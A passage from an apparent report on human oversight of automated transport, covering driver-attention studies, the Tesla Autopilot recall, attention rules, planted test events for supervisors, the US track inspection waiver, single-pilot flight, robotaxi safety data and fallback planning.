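Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared the crash rates of cars with and without partial automation, using Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The cars without it were the same or similar models and had only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, she found no lower crash rate in the cars with partial automation, and concluded that it works mainly as a convenience. The study covers early systems and compared cars by their equipment, so its results don't separate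 miles driven with the system on from miles driven with it off. Her earlier work had found that forward collision warning combined with automatic emergency braking roughly halved rear-end crashes. The safety evidence is therefore much stronger for braking systems that act only when needed than for systems that drive while a person watches.

Ian Reagan and colleagues at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 volunteers for a month. Half drove a Volvo with partial automation and half drove a Range Rover with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed but does not steer. By the end of the month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement while using the system as they had been at the start. They were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. The sample was small, but the study found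 a change within the same drivers that a short trial with new users would have missed.

A later study by Alexandra Mueller and colleagues recorded 14 people using Tesla's Autopilot for a month. Over roughly 12,000 miles, they triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention or put their hands on the wheel, or one every 3.2 miles according to the NTSB. They usually responded within about three seconds. Warnings escalated beyond the first reminder much less often after the first week, but the drivers had also learned how the reminders were spaced and fitted other activities in between. Fewer escalated warnings can therefore mean that drivers are watching the road more, or that they have become better at answering the warnings.

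Owners' beliefs also vary with the product. In an IIHS survey of regular users of three manufacturers' systems, the share who felt comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, although none of the cars was. Owners who were more comfortable doing so also said they did more things other than driving.

### The Autopilot investigation and recall

NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after Teslas repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles. At the time, the system measured attention mainly by whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the wheel, which is a poor indicator of where the driver is looking. Before a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

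NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and had enough information in 109 of them to judge when the hazard came into view. An attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these, and at least ten seconds before in 19. Many drivers therefore failed to act on hazards that were in plain view for longer than the Philadelphia driver had. Because the review covered only crashes, it cannot show how often Tesla drivers caught a failure in time.

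In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every one it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. Tesla did not accept NHTSA's analysis but agreed to update the software. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, having linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of the system. The agency described a gap between what drivers expected Autopilot to do and what it could do.

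When NHTSA closed that investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked. It had found crashes in cars with the update, and it objected that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. That inquiry was still open in 2025. Crashes after the update do not prove that it failed, because a remedy can prevent many crashes without preventing all of them. To judge whether the update worked, NHTSA needs to know how many miles were driven with Autopilot on before and after it.

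### Comparing the remedies

The remedies differ in how much they still depend on the driver.

| Remedy | What it can do | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Attention alerts | Bring the driver's eyes back, usually within seconds | They start after the lapse, and only if the sensor detects it |
| Lockout after repeated lapses | Gives the driver a reason to avoid further alerts | It has the same blind spots as the alerts that trigger it |
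| Limits on where the system works | Keep it off roads it cannot handle | Both BlueCruise crashes happened on approved roads |
| Limits on speed | Give driver and sensors more time, and reduce the harm if both fail | The car must know the true limit, and the driver must not be able to override it by a wide margin |
| Other safety systems kept on | Preserve a control that does not need the driver's attention | They help only with hazards they can detect |

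Better alerts could have helped most in San Antonio, where the driver was sober, close to the speed limit and looking at a screen. In Philadelphia, a lower speed would have been more dependable, because it works even when the driver is too drunk to respond to an alert. Keeping emergency braking on has almost no downside, but it was on in both crashes and prevented neither. Better braking could help. From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid a stopped vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, and to apply the brakes at speeds up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph would hit at about 39 mph. A serious or fatal injury is far less likely at that speed.

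Some designers try to keep the driver involved in steering instead of checking for lapses in attention. A system may stay on while the driver adjusts the car's position, or hold the lane a little less precisely so that the driver has something to correct. Research cited by the NTSB found that this kind of shared steering improved engagement. It cannot help in a hands-free mode, because the driver is no longer steering.

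An operator choosing among these measures should first limit speed and location to reduce the attention the job requires, then use alerts to support the attention it still requires. A lockout that hands full control to someone who has just proved inattentive is safe only if the vehicle either makes sure they have taken over or can stop itself in a safe place.

### What the rules require

Rules on operator attention are older than driver-facing cameras. Many trains have a vigilance device that brakes if the driver does not press a pedal or button at intervals. Most large ships must carry a bridge watch alarm, which the officer typically has to reset every 3 to 12 minutes. If nobody resets it, it sounds on the bridge and then alerts other officers. Both devices can detect a person who has fallen asleep or collapsed. Neither would have helped on the Royal Majesty, whose officers were awake but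 plotting the wrong position.

Rules for cars now cover where the driver is looking. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for cars sold in Europe, sets stricter tests than Ford's system was built to meet. To earn top marks, a car must warn a driver who looks away for more than three seconds. It must also detect repeated glances away from the road that add up to 10 seconds within any 30, a count that resets only when the driver looks at the road for at least two seconds. It must recognise phone use as well, including when the phone is held high on the steering wheel. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 seconds in 30, so he would have exceeded the 10-second limit unless he looked back at the road for at least two seconds in between. The recordings do not show whether he did. Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but EU law has separately required distraction warnings in new models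 since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

UN Regulation No. 171 came into force in September 2024 and covers partial automation in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, to prompt a driver who looks away for about five seconds, and to escalate if the driver does not respond. Ford's five-second timer is at least as strict. The San Antonio crash showed that the reset rule matters as much as the time limit, so an assessor should ask about both.

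Article 14 of the EU AI Act is more general. Once the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems take effect, providers will have to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. But awareness is a weak remedy, since the laboratory work on automation bias found that people who knew an aid was imperfect still treated the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong. Article 14 also does not require anyone to measure how often the overseer catches a failure.

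Its reach into transport is also limited, because the Act leaves cars, aircraft, trains and ship equipment to their own approval laws. Article 14 does not apply to them directly, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. The Act does apply directly to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, so Article 14 could cover a city's AI traffic-control system but not the partially automated cars on the same roads.

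### Measuring attention with planted test events

None of these rules supplies the catch rate that a safety assessment needs. A camera records where the driver's eyes point, and in both BlueCruise crashes it classified the driver as attentive. Alert counts have a similar weakness, since drivers learn to avoid triggering alerts. Real failures are too rare to provide a reliable estimate, and the company may not hear about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB.

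Airports have the same problem with baggage screening, because a screener may work for years without seeing a bomb. Their solution is threat image projection, in which software occasionally inserts a stored picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it presses a button and learns at once that it was a test. If the screener lets the bag through, the machine reports the miss. Managers regularly get results from screeners doing their normal job, with the usual hours and distractions.

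The method suits transport jobs in which a person supervises through a screen, such as watching several driverless shuttles from a control room. A planted event could be a pedestrian added to a video feed, or a vehicle symbol that drifts off its route without an alarm. It alters only what the supervisor sees for a few seconds and leaves the automation alone, unlike the fault tests used to check backups. Even so, it needs rules:

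- The event should copy a failure for which the inventory shows the person as the main control, and the automation should stay silent, as it would in a real miss.
- The correct response should be harmless, such as marking the object on the screen. The system must never block a real stop command.
- The event must vanish when the supervisor responds, when time runs out, or when a real hazard appears.
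- Timing should be random and spread over whole shifts, including the last hour of the night.
- Supervisors should know that tests happen, but not when. The results should lead first to changes in workload, displays and shift length, because people who fear punishment will look for ways to recognise the tests.

A driver who swerves to avoid a false hazard placed in traffic could cause a real crash, so tests that use false hazards on drivers, pilots or ships' officers need a simulator or a closed course. Testing a full response, such as braking or taking over the steering, also needs one of these settings, because marking an object on a screen shows only that the supervisor noticed it.

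Planting test events also changes the attention it is meant to measure, because people find rare things harder to spot. In one experiment cited by the NTSB, people who watched brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one. If a supervisor who would normally see one failure a year now sees two tests a shift, the catch rate will probably rise. That helps while the tests continue, but an operator that runs them for a month, records a good score and stops has measured a level of attention that may not last.

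### How many events are enough

If supervisors catch 45 of 50 planted events, the observed catch rate is 90%, but chance could easily have moved the count by a few events either way. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 79% to 96%.

The lower end of the interval is what matters for safety. In the earlier example, the person had to catch at least 80% of the automation's misses to meet the safety target. A score of 45 out of 50 does not establish this, because the lower end of its interval is below 80%. With 90 out of 100, the interval narrows to about 83% to 94%, and the operator can claim with reasonable confidence that the person meets the 80% requirement.

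Detecting a decline takes more events because both the old rate and the new one are uncertain. The table gives the number of events needed in each of two periods for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90%, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Catch rate falls from 90% to | Events needed in each period |
|---|---|
| 85% | About 690 |
| 80% | About 200 |
| 70% | About 60 |

Fifty events per period would therefore probably reveal a collapse but not a fall from 90% to 80%, which would double the number of failures that get through. A control room with ten supervisors, each facing two planted events a week, would need ten weeks to collect 200 events and could then compare one ten-week period with the next. Checking the running total every week and reacting to the first bad result would produce too many false alarms, unless the operator uses a method designed for repeated checks.

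These figures assume that every event is an independent trial with the same chance of success, but some people, shifts and kinds of event are harder than others. If ten supervisors face five events each and catch 45 of the 50 in total, one supervisor may account for all five misses. The catch rate is then zero whenever that supervisor is on duty alone. Five events are too few to judge one person fairly, but missing all five is reason enough to find out what was happening at that desk.

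## Deciding whether a human check may be reduced or removed

An operator that knows how often its people catch what the automation misses may conclude that some of their checks are no longer worth keeping. That can be the right decision. A manager can reach it in five steps:

1. List what the human check finds, using both the records and the people who do the work, as for the control inventory.
2. Mark what the automated check also finds, and how soon.
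3. Price the gap. For each hazard that only the person finds, work out how much longer it will go unnoticed and how dangerous it can become in that time. Then count what the operation gains, including any injuries, delays and mistakes that the human check causes.
4. Run a trial, first on paper. Keep the check going and record everything it finds that the operation would otherwise have found late or not at all.
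5. Decide in advance which results will bring the check back, and keep enough trained people to restore it.

The check should stay if a hazard that only people can find could cause harm within the longer interval between checks and nothing else guards against it. It should also stay if no measurement would show that removing it had been a mistake.

Deciding whether to reduce a human check requires considering the defects the automation misses as well as those it finds. Railway Age's *Timeout for Tech* points out that failures come from the defects an inspection misses. These are hard to count, as a current dispute over American railroad track shows.

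### The track inspection waiver

US rules dating from 1971 require railroads to inspect busy main lines by eye twice a week. Inspectors walk the track or drive along it in a truck with rail wheels. The automated alternative is a track geometry measurement system, which uses lasers and cameras on a locomotive or railcar to measure the distance between the rails, their alignment and their relative height. It flags faults for a person to review, so it is less autonomous than a ship's autopilot, but it can displace a human check just as well.

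In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade body, asked for its members to be allowed to inspect track by eye much less often where they measured it automatically. Its lawyer argued in *TGMS Waiver Petition* (Gordon, 2025) that the machines would find defects earlier and expose fewer inspectors to injury. The regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA, 2025), granted part of the request by letter on 5 December 2025. The waiver lasts five years and is open to any railroad that meets its conditions.

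| | Existing rule | Railroads' request | FRA's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Automated geometry measurement | Not part of this rule | Monthly | Monthly |
| Limit on geometry defects per 100 miles tested | None | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Limit on severe geometry defects per 100 miles tested | None | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Time allowed to act on the machine's findings | Not part of this rule | 72 hours after the test, or 48 if severe | 24 hours after a qualified person's review, or at once if severe |
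| Return to the old frequency | Not applicable | After two months over a limit | From the next inspection week |

Track is divided into classes, each with its own top speed. A geometry defect counts towards the first limit if the rules would require trains to slow by at least one class, and it is severe if they would require two or more. Every reading the machine flags counts unless a qualified reviewer finds it wrong, and someone must then check each defect on site.

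The 24 hours start when the reviewer validates the data, whereas the 72 hours the railroads asked for would have started with the test. FRA requires a prompt review but sets no deadline for it. If a review took more than two days, a railroad could have longer to act on an ordinary defect than it had asked for.

### What inspectors and machines each find

Before starting, railroads must send FRA a month of inspection records. The track workers' union, the Brotherhood of Maintenance of Way Employes Division (BMWED), has published counts from the BNSF, Union Pacific and CSX submissions.

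| Railroad | Defects found by inspectors | Of these, geometry defects | Defects found by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |
| CSX (April 2026) | 252 | 0 | 60 |

About 98% of the defects that BNSF and Union Pacific inspectors found were unrelated to track geometry, as were all the defects that CSX inspectors found. The machines detected far more geometry defects than the inspectors did. The two checks overlap very little, so neither is much of a backup for the other.

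These are raw counts chosen by a party to the dispute, and they count overgrown vegetation the same as a broken rail. Only the CSX figures include mileages, which give rates of 0.44 defects per 100 miles of visual inspection and 0.22 per 100 miles of automated testing. When CSX inspectors checked the defects the machine had reported, they could not find a third of them. Some of those were presumably false alarms, but a machine that measures track under a train's weight may also detect movement that disappears once the train has gone.

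Both sides quote more striking numbers. The Association of American Railroads' fact sheet *Enhancing Rail Safety Through Automated Track Inspections* (2025) mentions a test in which automation found 200 times as many defects as visual inspection. According to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, BNSF reported 4.54 defects per 100 miles where it combined automated inspection with fewer visual inspections, against 0.01 from manual inspection. BNSF was arguing about geometry defects, which the machines are built to find. A comparison limited to broken ties would favour the inspectors just as heavily.

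The union, BMWED, claims that machines can detect only 26% of track defects, but its wording varies. On one page it applies the remaining 74% both to all track defects and to the defects that inspectors find, while on an older page it says that machines can find a quarter of the defects listed in FRA's safety standards. The share of listed defect types that machines can detect is a very different measure from the share of defects on the track that they can detect. The railroads' own counts are better evidence for the union's point than the percentage is.

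A list of defects can also leave out part of the inspector's job. France, Melnik and colleagues (2021) modelled each action in the inspection process and asked how it could lead to a hazard. Their report for FRA, *Reducing Hazards Associated with Visual and Automation-Aided Track Inspections*, compares visual inspection alone with visual inspection supported by staffed and unstaffed measuring vehicles, using interviews at three passenger railroads. Its recommendations stress communication, hands-on training and pressure on resources, none of which would appear in a table of defects. The researchers did not study a system without visual inspection.

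### Pricing the gap

If a defect that only a person can see appears at a random moment and the next inspection finds it, it goes undetected for an average of half the interval between inspections. The last column below assumes that each inspection has a 50% chance of finding it. In general, if the interval is T and each inspection finds the defect with probability d, the average time undetected is T × (1/d − 1/2).

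| Schedule | Average wait if the next inspection finds it | Longest wait | Average wait if each inspection finds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a week | 1.75 days | 3.5 days | 5.25 days |
| Once a week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 10.5 days |
| Twice a month | 7.6 days | 15.2 days | 22.8 days |

If ten such defects appear on a territory every week and each inspection finds them all, about 2.5 are undetected at any moment under the old schedule. The number rises to 5 under the waiver and would have been about 11 under the railroads' proposal.

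Whether the extra days matter depends on how fast a defect becomes dangerous. The railroads' petition says that conditions the machines cannot detect are "slower growth in nature", but gives no growth rates. Another two days hardly matter for a tie that rots over years, and even two inspections a week offer little protection against a washout that would derail the next train. The schedule matters most for defects that become dangerous within a few days to a couple of weeks. If inspections are evenly spaced and miss nothing, a defect that becomes dangerous five days after it is first visible will always be found in time with two inspections a week, 71% of the time with one a week, and 33% of the time with two a month.

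However, if a railroad used to measure its track every three months and now does so monthly, it finds the defects that only the machine detects about 30 days sooner, after an average of 15 days instead of 46. In a rough comparison using CSX's April figures, finding 60 machine-only defects 30 days sooner saves about 1,800 days of exposure, while finding 252 person-only defects 1.75 days later adds about 440. If only the two-thirds of machine finds that inspectors confirmed are counted, the first figure falls to about 1,200. The comparison strongly supports the railroads' case, provided that a day of exposure is equally dangerous for both kinds of defect, which nobody has shown.

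The calculation also assumes that more measurement requires less visual inspection. The union replies that railroads were always free to use the machines as often as they liked, and CSX's machines tested 26,730 miles in April, before its waiver took effect. If a railroad would measure its track monthly anyway, the 1,800 days belong on both sides of the comparison and cancel out, leaving the 440 extra days as the waiver's effect.

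The railroads' best answer is that the waiver makes monthly measurement compulsory on the track it covers, and that the savings on inspections help pay for it. A regulator could also require the measurement without granting a waiver. FRA proposed a rule on automated inspection in 2024, and in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025), twelve senators asked it to finish that rule and reject the waiver. They objected that the railroads had not explained how checking for 17 other kinds of track problem up to 75% less often would prevent derailments.

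### Whether the limits would reveal a hidden defect

The defect limits that are supposed to bring back the second weekly inspection if the track deteriorates cover only geometry, such as the distance between the rails, their alignment and twist, and the speed a curve allows. A cracked rail or an obstruction that leaves the geometry unchanged does not count towards either limit, however long it goes unnoticed.

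The railroads say that most problems eventually change the geometry. Mike Rush of the AAR told reporters that if ties and ballast, the stone bed under the track, stop doing their job, the rails will move and the machine will detect it. A derailment in Toronto partly supports this argument. On 2 February 2026 a GO Transit commuter train derailed at Union Station, where the screws holding a rail were loose, missing or degraded across nine consecutive ties. The rail had shifted about 3.5 centimetres. CityNews' *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (2026) describes the official report, which found that visual inspection could not reliably show how firmly the screws still held. The operator measured the geometry there only once a year. Monthly measurement would have offered more chances to notice movement, although the report does not establish that the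 rail had moved before the day of the accident.

Even when a hidden fault does move the rails, the limits are too coarse for one bad site to make much difference. On 1,000 miles of tested track, a limit of 2.0 defects per 100 miles allows 20 defects, and the site adds only one. The railroad must repair that site, but it does not have to examine whether more inspections would have found the cause earlier.

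Averaging over large areas makes this worse. Railroads choose how to group their lines, and BNSF split nearly 24,000 track miles into two territories. In a hypothetical group of 12,000 miles, one 500-mile line could have 10 defects per 100 miles, five times the limit, while the rest has 0.5. The group would average 0.9 defects per 100 miles, so inspections would stay reduced everywhere, including on the bad line.

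FRA anticipated some ways of gaming the numbers. A railroad may not lower speeds across a whole line just before a test, so that defects no longer break the rules, and then raise them again without making repairs. FRA can also pause the waiver if its own inspectors' findings differ significantly from the railroad's, and this comparison could reveal defects that the machines cannot detect. The pause is at FRA's discretion, however, and no numerical threshold triggers it.

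A better trigger would be the share of defects that are severe when found, counting only those that people alone find. The total number of these defects is a poor guide because one weekly inspection finds everything that two would have found, only later, when more of them should be severe. If the severe share rose from 5% under the old schedule to 8%, a railroad would need about 1,060 of these defects from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. BNSF's inspectors recorded almost 7,000 non-geometry defects in the baseline alone, so the largest railroads could run this test within months.

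### The trials and the first results

The railroads' main evidence comes from test programmes that FRA began approving in 2018. On the tested track, geometry defects fell 92%, from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles. This is good evidence that measuring track geometry often and repairing the defects found improves it. It is much weaker evidence for cutting visual inspections, because several of the railroads kept inspecting at least as often as required during their tests. The tested track also started out better than average, since the industry-wide rate was 5.91 defects per 100 miles.

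Those same railroads were in a good position to run the trial on paper. An inspector who still goes out twice a week can record each new defect found on the second visit. Under the waiver, those defects would have waited until the following week. The railroad can judge how many would have become dangerous by then, without exposing any trains to the extra risk.

The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA)'s earlier refusals to let BNSF expand its programme led to a court case. According to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology, an appeals court called the agency's reasoning "arbitrary and capricious". The 2025 waiver is partly meant to collect better data. The FRA chose weekly inspections because they were the most common arrangement in the test programmes, and it will decide after the first year whether to allow fewer. It also warned railroads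 that data from lines where they had not reduced inspections could not show that reductions were safe.

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026. BNSF followed on its southern territory on 5 April, CSX in July and Norfolk Southern on 2 August. The union says it has confirmation that Union Pacific and BNSF cut visual inspections to once a week where the waiver had taken effect. It also says neither company supplied the full measurements behind its baseline, and that none of Union Pacific's groups had complete automated coverage in the relevant period. If so, FRA will struggle to compare conditions before and after the waiver took effect.

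Accidents that happen soon after a waiver takes effect are easy to misread. Four trains derailed just west of Altoona, Pennsylvania, in 2026, two of them after Norfolk Southern's waiver took effect. But Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports that the company said it had not reduced visual inspections in that region. If that is right, the waiver cannot have caused either derailment by reducing inspections.

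A fall in derailments would be just as hard to interpret. Derailments had already fallen 13.6% in 2025, before any railroad used the waiver, according to the Association of American Railroads' *FRA Data Confirm Freight Rail Achieved Record Safety Performance in 2025*. FRA requires each railroad to compare its track with its earlier condition but does not require a comparison group on the old schedule. Even with such a group, derailments are too rare to reveal a modest change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% increase, a study would need about 280 derailments on the old schedule and 350 on the new one, over the same amount of traffic. To detect a doubling, it would need about 23 and 46. The waiver's first year could therefore reveal a large loss of safety, but probably not a moderate one.

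### What the human check costs

Visual inspection is itself risky because inspectors walk beside live track and drive over road crossings. According to the railroads' fact sheet, slips and falls are the leading cause of employee injuries. Inspection vehicles also occupy track that trains could use. These are legitimate reasons to inspect less often, but the size of the benefit is unknown. FRA will accept a claim of fewer injuries only if the railroad can connect the reduction to fewer inspections, so a drop in injuries among train crews would not count.

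Inspectors also miss defects. In September 2021 an Amtrak train derailed on BNSF track near Joplin, Montana, killing three passengers. The NTSB found worn rail and other track defects, which the inspector had probably missed because of his workload (The Independent, *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*). Both sides can cite this accident. The railroads want to free inspectors from routine trips to spend longer on switches and other places where automated inspection works poorly, and Norfolk Southern says this happened in its 18-month test. Opponents quote the NTSB's conclusion that automated inspection "should not be used to supplant an inspector" (letter from House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats, 2025).

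Much therefore depends on how a railroad uses the hours it saves. Safety could improve if inspectors spend them examining switches more closely. If the railroad cuts jobs instead, as the train workers' union SMART-TD expects in FreightWaves' *Feds OK automation, say railroads can make fewer visual track safety checks*, it loses both that benefit and the ability to restore inspections. A railroad that exceeds a limit must double its inspections from the next inspection week, which is impossible without the inspectors. None of the waiver's conditions requires a railroad to redeploy inspectors or keep them in reserve.

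A bill called the Secure Tracks Act would write twice-weekly inspection into law. That would prevent a premature decision to reduce or remove the human check, but it would also make it harder to act on any good evidence the waiver produces.

### The second airline pilot

A missed track inspection can often be done a few days later, but a pilot who collapses must be replaced within minutes or less. Airliners normally have two pilots at the controls, and long flights carry a third or fourth so that the pilots can take turns resting. Airbus and Dassault have explored what the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. Both would be at the controls for take-off and landing. Flying with only one pilot aboard would be a much larger change.

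EASA commissioned a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study flights in which one pilot flies while the other rests. The study, published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpits, such flights could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as those with two pilots at the controls. The lone pilot might fall ill or become drowsy unnoticed, and would have nobody to cross-check a decision. The resting pilot might wake up groggy, and the controls would be unattended whenever the lone pilot went to the toilet. EASA has since turned to "smart cockpit" technology, which could improve two-pilot flights before anyone uses it to justify having only one pilot at the controls.

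The manufacturers say the change would be gradual, limited to the quietest part of the flight and subject to regulators' approval. Pilots' unions, including the European Cockpit Association and the US Air Line Pilots Association, insist on two rested pilots at the controls throughout and see the proposal as a way to save money. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because airlines would need fewer pilots on long flights. The evidence currently favours the unions on extended minimum-crew operations, because equal safety has not been demonstrated in today's cockpits, but a future design might achieve it.

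Assessing this gap starts with what the second pilot does. In the NASA-funded study *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) derived a list of tasks from the way two pilots cooperate. It includes monitoring instruments and weather, talking to controllers, checking reference material, doing calculations and working through checklists. They also identify a deeper difficulty, which is that safety cases for aircraft automation currently rely on handing control to a person when something goes wrong. An automated replacement for that person therefore has to deal with the failures that earlier automation was allowed to pass on.

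The rate at which pilots fall ill in flight gives an idea of how reliable the replacement must be. DeJohn, Wolbrink and Larcher reported in 2006 that US airline pilots became incapacitated or impaired in flight at a rate of 0.058 per 100,000 flight hours. Halving this to allow for one pilot instead of two gives roughly one case in 3.4 million hours. If the target were the usual one for aircraft systems, one catastrophe in a billion hours, the automation and the sleeping colleague together would have to cope with all but about one case in 290. The true requirement is probably looser, because an aircraft in cruise can fly on autopilot for some time. However, the estimate leaves out drowsiness, which is far more common than collapse.

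Getting a colleague back to the cockpit may not be enough either. When the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009, the captain was resting and two other pilots were at the controls. He returned about a minute and a half later, after the aircraft had stalled, and did not work out what was happening before it hit the sea, killing all 228 people aboard.

People can also be the hazard, and Alves and colleagues acknowledge that automation could improve safety by removing human error. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the aircraft, killing 150 people. The crash shows the risk of relying on a human pilot, but it also shows the risk of having only one in the cockpit, because the co-pilot was able to do this while he was alone.

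### The driver in robotaxis

Robotaxi companies have already removed the driver, and the results for the largest US fleet, Waymo's, look good. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles in four US cities with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%.

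The authors worked for Waymo. The company also studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re, and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than for human drivers. Insurance claims are a useful second measure because they do not depend on the police recording a crash, but this study was not independent either. Abdel-Aty and Ding, at the University of Central Florida, used public crash reports in a 2024 paper and found that automated vehicles did better in most situations but worse at dawn and dusk and when turning. Their data mixed different companies and test vehicles and did not include miles driven, so they could not calculate a crash rate for any one fleet.

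Waymo's advantage over the human benchmark is large enough that modest errors in the benchmark would probably not erase it. Setting the benchmark requires judgement because many minor crashes go unreported and the researchers have to adjust for them. The benchmark also covers ordinary drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones, and the Waymo miles were mostly on city streets. The result applies to Waymo's cars on those roads, and another company cannot use it as evidence for its own cars.

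The 56.7 million miles are too few to show that the fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so average human driving over that distance would involve about 0.7 deaths. To claim with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the national average, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated 275 million in 2016, using a slightly lower death rate. After any software change, it is also unclear how many of the earlier miles still count.

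The studies also compare a robotaxi with a person driving an ordinary car. That comparison suits a city deciding whether to allow the service. A company deciding whether to remove the safety driver from its test cars needs to compare the same automation with and without one. After the Tempe crash, it should not assume that the safety driver catches many of the automation's mistakes. But if the cars still need the driver to be acceptably safe, a low catch rate is a reason to keep testing rather than remove the driver.

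Crash statistics can miss part of what a driver does, just as track geometry limits miss anything that leaves the geometry unchanged. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software that December. Because no child was hit, those trips would have counted as safe in a study of injury crashes.

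A driver also has to respond after a collision. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. A person at the wheel would probably have got out to look. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. A company that no longer has drivers in its cars cannot put them back the following week, so it and its regulator need to agree before launch which events, including ones that hurt nobody, will require taking the cars off the road.

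## Preparing to run without the automated function

Once an operation has reduced its human checks, it depends more heavily on its fallback for when the autonomous function fails. A fallback needs five things:

- a way to notice the failure, even when the function reports no fault
- a safe state to go to, such as a parked car or a train held at a station
- people with current skills who are on duty or within reach
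- written procedures that name who decides to switch over, what to do first and how to return to normal
- enough capacity for everything that will need help at the same moment

The procedures should be short and rehearsed. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that stress and information overload in a crisis narrow people's attention and lead to more misjudgments.

### Stopping safely and continuing to serve

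Some fallbacks only bring an operation to a safe stop, while others keep part of the service running. When the UK's flight plan system failed in 2023, the result was a safe stop with very little service. An operator may accept that outcome, but it should know in advance which kind of fallback it has.

Stopping is not always safe. A train can usually wait at a red signal for an hour without endangering anyone, but a car that stops in a traffic lane may block an ambulance even if its own passengers are safe. A hundred cars stopped at once can obstruct a whole district. The safe state for a fleet therefore has to include somewhere to put the vehicles and a way to get them there.

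For an aircraft in flight, the safe state is a landing at another airport. In January 2025, a Ryanair flight from London Luton abandoned its landing at Vilnius at about 850 feet and diverted to Warsaw. Lithuanian aviation authorities attributed this to GPS interference. The aircraft landed safely because it had enough fuel and an airport within range, but its passengers ended up in Poland instead of Lithuania.

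To keep running when the automated function is unavailable, a service needs a second way of navigating. Finnair suspended flights to Tartu, Estonia, for about a month in 2024 because the approaches there relied on GPS and interference had forced two flights to turn back. It resumed the flights once the airport had an approach that used ground-based radio beacons.

Interference can be jamming or spoofing, and jamming is much easier to notice. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so a well-designed receiver indicates that it has lost them. Spoofing replaces them with false signals, and the receiver may go on showing a believable position. A crew can detect spoofing only by comparing that position with another source, such as radar, a ground beacon or the view from the bridge. Interference can also affect every ship or aircraft in an area at once, so a controller who could easily guide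 one lost aircraft may have to guide 20.

An accident that happens during interference was not necessarily caused by it. The tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided off the United Arab Emirates in June 2025, when interference was widespread in the region, but the country's energy ministry attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement.

### The lost speed limits on the Cambrian line

*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), a report by the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes a railway in Wales that had a safe state, trained staff and a written procedure, but for about 11 hours nobody noticed that they were needed.

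The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to the Welsh coast. Since 2011 they have used a pilot installation of the European Rail Traffic Management System, which replaces trackside signals with a display in the driver's cab and automatically supervises the train's speed. In October 2017, seven temporary speed limits were in force, all near level crossings where people could not see far enough along the track. The lower speeds gave them time to cross. Someone who can see 100 metres of track has 12 seconds before a train arrives at 30 km/h, but only 4.5 seconds at 80 km/h.

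Signallers at Machynlleth entered temporary speed limits into a computer system called GEST. GEST passed them to the radio block centre, the computer that sends each train its permission to proceed and its maximum speed. The radio block centre stored permanent speed limits in memory that survived a restart, but it lost the temporary ones, so GEST had to send them again.

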